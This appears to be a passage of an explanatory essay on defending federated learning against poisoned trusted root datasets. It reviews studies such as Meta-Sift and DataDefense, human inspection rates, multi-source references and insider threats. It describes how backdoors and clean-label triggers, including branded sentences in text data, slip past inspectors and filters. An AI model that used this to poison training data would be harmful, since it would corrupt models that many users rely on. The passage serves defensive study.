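|---|---|---|---|---|---|
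| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3% | 50% |
| MNTD, finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (AUC) | 99.9% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 19% | 63% | 97% |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 13% | 82% | 97% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91% | 82% | 70% |

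The Frequency Detector did worse than guessing after a single poisoned image entered its trusted set. I-BAU fine-tunes a backdoored model to remove the link between the trigger and the target label, but fine-tuning on the contaminated set kept reinforcing that link. Zeng and colleagues conclude that poisoning less than 1% of the trusted data is enough to cause a dramatic decline in performance, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%.

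MW-Net resembles FLTrust most closely. It gives training examples more weight when learning from them improves results on the clean set, much as FLTrust gives more weight to clients that agree with its root dataset. MW-Net still helped when 20 of the 100 images in that set were mislabeled. This agrees with the simple model of wrong labels, but the test included no triggers, so it doesn't show that FLTrust would tolerate a poisoned root dataset.

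### Checking by hand

Zeng and colleagues also hired 48 experts from three data-labeling companies. Each inspected 1,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of them poisoned, and decided whether each image was clean and matched its label.

The experts missed about 8% of images with only a wrong label and 11% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. They did far worse on attacks that slightly alter an image but keep its correct label. They missed over 86% of these images, which is hardly better than picking at random. For example, an attacker can add a faint pattern to pictures of dogs so that the model learns to associate the pattern with dogs, then add the same pattern to a picture of a cat to make the model call it a dog. The experts also rejected 9% of the clean images.

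Suppose 1% of a source is poisoned and these error rates still apply. Inspection lowers the chance of at least one bad example among 100 from 63% to about 9% if the bad examples only have wrong labels. If they are subtly altered images with correct labels, it lowers the chance only to 61%. Keeping only the images that three inspectors all accept would catch more bad examples if the inspectors' mistakes were independent, but it would also discard a quarter of the clean images. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because an image that fools one person is likely to fool another.

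The study used only low-resolution photographs. Poisoned text can also look normal, for example a sentence that praises a brand, even though it has no pixels to alter invisibly. Staff who write their own examples avoid this problem because they know where every sentence came from.

### Checking by software

Automatic tools were not good enough either. Zeng and colleagues tested whether five outlier-detection tools could each select 1,000 clean images from poisoned CIFAR-10 data. In the main comparison, which covered four kinds of attack, no tool selected only clean images for the attacked class, and many did worse than random selection.

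One tool for selecting clean data uses model inversion to reconstruct a typical image of each class from a model trained on all the data, then chooses the real images closest to it. When tested against a subtle backdoor, all 100 images it chose for the attacked class were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues don't explain why, but the reconstructed image may have contained the trigger. A server that reconstructs its trusted data from a poisoned global model could reproduce the trigger in the same way.

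These results also cast some doubt on BR-DRAG's root dataset, because Xiao and colleagues vet it with an outlier filter and a tool for finding wrong labels. The evidence is indirect, since Zeng and colleagues tested different tools.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained on clean data makes large errors on poisoned data. It divides a dataset D into a part B for training and a remainder for testing, and looks for the division that maximizes

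total loss on D \ B of a model trained on B

Suppose a folder of 1,000 "dog" pictures includes 100 pictures of cats. A model trained on the 900 dog pictures will have a high loss on the cat pictures. If the training set B includes some of the cat pictures, the model learns to label cats as dogs, and its loss on the remaining cat pictures falls. The best division therefore puts the dog pictures in B and leaves the cat pictures out.

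Trying every way of dividing the data would be impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small neural network sets the weights from each example's loss, and Meta-Sift adjusts this network while it trains the model. It does this several times, then randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images and averages the weights each one gets. The images with the highest average weight in each class become the trusted set.

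Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 with no poisoned ones among them under any of the 12 attacks tested. It also chose clean sets from three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. It took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10, while the slowest of the other tools took seven hours. Using images Meta-Sift chose, I-BAU reduced one backdoor's success rate on traffic signs to 11%. The rate was 13% with a set known to be clean and 97% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

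Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks in which the attacker knew exactly how Meta-Sift works and altered the poisoned images to raise the weights it gave them. The weights rose, but the top 1,000 images were still clean. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a better attack exists.

A carmaker could use Meta-Sift to choose root images from a large public collection of traffic signs. It needs a large pool because only about the top 5% was reliably clean across the tests. It also assumes that most examples in every class are clean. It can't find the one bad sentence among 100 that employees wrote, and its tests cover only image classification.

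Meta-Sift may also make the root dataset less representative. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it selects images that are more consistent than those in a random clean sample, which would explain why some defenses worked slightly better with the images it selected. A root dataset of very typical examples would be unfair to the dialect writer, whose honest sentences are also hard to predict for a model trained on everyone else's.

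### Learning from data that may be bad

*A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Purohit, Das and colleagues, 2023) presents DataDefense, which does not require a clean dataset. The server holds 100 examples marked as clean and 400 unmarked ones, of which 300 are clean and 100 carry the attack.

In each round, a detector ranks the examples by how likely they are to be poisoned and marks the top 20% as poisoned. A second model then weights the clients using their loss on the examples marked clean, their loss on those marked poisoned and their distance from the global model. The server can therefore use the poisoned examples it detects to give less weight to clients that produce the attacker's answers on them.

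The detector learns from the current global model. If the model gives an example's label a probability of p, training minimizes the sum over all examples of

γ · [−ln(1 − p) + ln p]

where γ is the detector's score between 0 and 1. At p = 0.05 the bracket is about −2.9, so training raises the score. At p = 0.9 it is about +2.2, so training lowers it. In other words, the detector tends to mark an example as poisoned when the global model disagrees with its label.

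Purohit and colleagues had a malicious client attack in every tenth round. The table shows the attack success rate after 1,500 rounds.

| Attack | No defense | Best of nine other defenses | DataDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Airlines planes labeled as trucks | 66% | 28% | 15% |
| Cars with a colored patch labeled as birds | 97% | 12% | 2% |
| Historical 7s labeled as 1s | 93% | 13% | 4% |
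| Positive tweets about a film director labeled negative | 100% | 30% | 4% |

None of the nine other defenses uses trusted data, so the results don't show whether DataDefense is better than FLTrust. DataDefense did tolerate mistakes in its supposedly clean examples. When 15% of them were wrongly marked, the colored-patch attack succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 3% when all were marked correctly.

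This is the most encouraging result on contaminated trusted data, but it depends on the server having examples of the right attack. The poisoned examples in the experiments came from the same distribution as the attacker's, and Purohit and colleagues leave examples from other distributions to future work. A keyboard company would have to guess which brand or phrase an attacker might choose and estimate how much of its dataset is poisoned. When the server marked 30% of the examples as poisoned instead of the true 20%, the colored-patch attack's success rate rose from 2% to 11%.

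The detector could also mistake poisoned examples for clean ones, and clean ones for poisoned. If a backdoor gets into the global model, the model predicts the attacker's labels, and the poisoned examples start to look clean. A correctly labeled example of unusual handwriting may look poisoned because the model misclassifies it. DataDefense would then penalize clients whose models classify it correctly.

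### Several sources that must agree

A provider could collect 100 examples from each of three sources, compute a separate reference from each, and give every client the median of its three scores. An attacker would then need bad examples in at least two sources. The next table shows the chance of this, assuming the sources are independent and one bad example is enough to corrupt a reference.

| Share of each source that is poisoned | One source | Middle of three scores | Lowest of three scores |
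|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 63% | 70% | 25% |

Using the middle score helps only if each set is more likely to be clean than not. If the server uses the lowest score instead, an attacker has to corrupt all three sets to promote a backdoor. But a single bad set can then block honest clients, and the dialect writer will get a zero if any set lacks the dialect.

Independent sources are also hard to find. STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so using both would count the same pictures twice. Image generators are trained on the public web, where many datasets also originate. Employees' sentences, consenting users' samples and public text are more independent of each other, but combining all three is more expensive and brings back the privacy risk of collecting samples.

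A provider could also treat the participants as separate sources, as Kabir and colleagues do.

### Giving some examples more influence

Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, dividing the root dataset into subsets with different levels of trust, so that the more trusted ones have a larger effect. Suppose 20 examples come from staff and count five times each, while 80 come from the internet and count once. One bad download then makes up 0.6% of the total weight instead of 1%. In the toy example with r = 50, the honest update again scores higher than the malicious one, 0.92 to 0.84. But if the bad example came from a staff member, it would do more harm than under equal weighting, and the honest update would score 0.55 to the malicious one's 0.97.

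*FoggyTrust* (2026) uses a different kind of hierarchy, dividing clients into groups of ten and computing trust scores within each group. This helped against clients that manipulated their updates directly but not against flipped labels on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the failure to group size, since a group of ten tolerates less error than FLTrust's 100 clients. Splitting a root dataset of 100 examples into sets of 20 could cause a similar problem, because each set would give a much noisier reference.

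Limiting the pull of every example would deal with the problem more directly. If no example could pull harder than the average clean one, r could not exceed 1, and the attacker in the toy example would need 29 bad examples instead of one. The server has enough compute to calculate 100 pulls separately. But the limit would also weaken rare clean examples, which pull hard because the model hasn't learned them yet.

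### Insiders

A root dataset that employees write is safe from attackers on the web but not from the employees themselves. If five people write 20 sentences each, one malicious employee controls 20% of the data, which is five times what the toy attack requires at r = 10. If 50 people write two sentences each, one malicious employee controls only 2%.

An engineer with access to the server could change the dataset after everyone has checked it. The provider can guard against this by recording a hash of the approved version and having the server check the dataset against it before every round, as long as the same engineer can't change the hash.

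An enclave could keep that record out of the engineer's control. If one of the publicly logged programs in Google's system contained the hash of the trusted sentences and ran only with those sentences, nobody could replace them unnoticed. The hash would only prove that the dataset hadn't changed, so it wouldn't reveal whether an insider had poisoned the data before approval.
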